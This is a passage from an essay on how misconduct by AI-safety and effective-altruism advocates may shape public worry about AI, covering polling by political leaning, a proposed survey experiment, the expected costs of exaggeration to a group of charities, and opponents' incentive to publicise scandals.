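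A national average can also hide changes that cancel out. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If the attacks on EA made liberals ten points more worried and conservatives ten points less, a poll of the whole country might show no change.

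An experiment could isolate the effect of hearing about misconduct fairly cheaply. Researchers would tell a random half of their participants that a convicted fraudster had been a large donor to AI safety, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone how dangerous AI is. If 63% of the uninformed half saw at least a moderate risk, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall. Other groups could read about a faked safety experiment or a harassment case, to test whether people discount a warning about AI more when the misconduct is more relevant to it.

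### What it costs a cause

Barnes's participants rejected claims partly because of who made them, and some of those claims could have been true. People can reject a warning for the same reason. If AI is as dangerous as the advocates think, a scandal that makes legislators ignore them could lead to deaths, even though the scandal isn't evidence about the danger. Advocates who believe the danger is large therefore have a reason to behave unusually well. An advocate who thinks that saving the world excuses a lie also has to consider everyone who will stop listening if the lie is discovered.

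Someone deciding whether to exaggerate for a good cause is likely to give too little weight to the damage from exposure, because much of it falls on other people. Suppose a charity could raise an extra $2 million by exaggerating its results, with a 10% chance of exposure. If it were exposed, it would raise nothing extra, and it and nine similar charities would each lose $3 million in donations. The charity's expected gain is 0.9 × $2 million − 0.1 × $3 million, or $1.5 million. For the ten charities together, the expected result is 0.9 × $2 million − 0.1 × $30 million, a loss of $1.2 million. The other nine therefore have good reason to insist on audits and to expel anyone who cheats.

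Fear for a cause's reputation can also lead people to hide misconduct, which leaves the offender free to do it again and adds a second scandal if the cover-up comes out. Attari's finding that reform repairs much of the damage suggests that correcting misconduct is the better response, though the finding concerns carbon footprints and may not extend to crimes.

Opponents of AI safety have an incentive to publicise misconduct by its advocates. To refute the argument about AI they would have to understand it, whereas a story about a fraudster or a conflict of interest is easy to tell and, on Barnes's evidence, can be as persuasive as pointing out a real flaw. Barnes and colleagues note that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine. Advocates of AI safety can use the same method against AI companies, for example by publicising accusations that Altman misled his board.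 Publicising real misconduct is often a public service, and reporters exposed much of what anyone knows about FTX and about harassment in EA. But people choose which scandals to publicise partly by whom they will hurt, so how much scandal a reader hears about a cause depends on how many opponents it has as well as on how its members behave.
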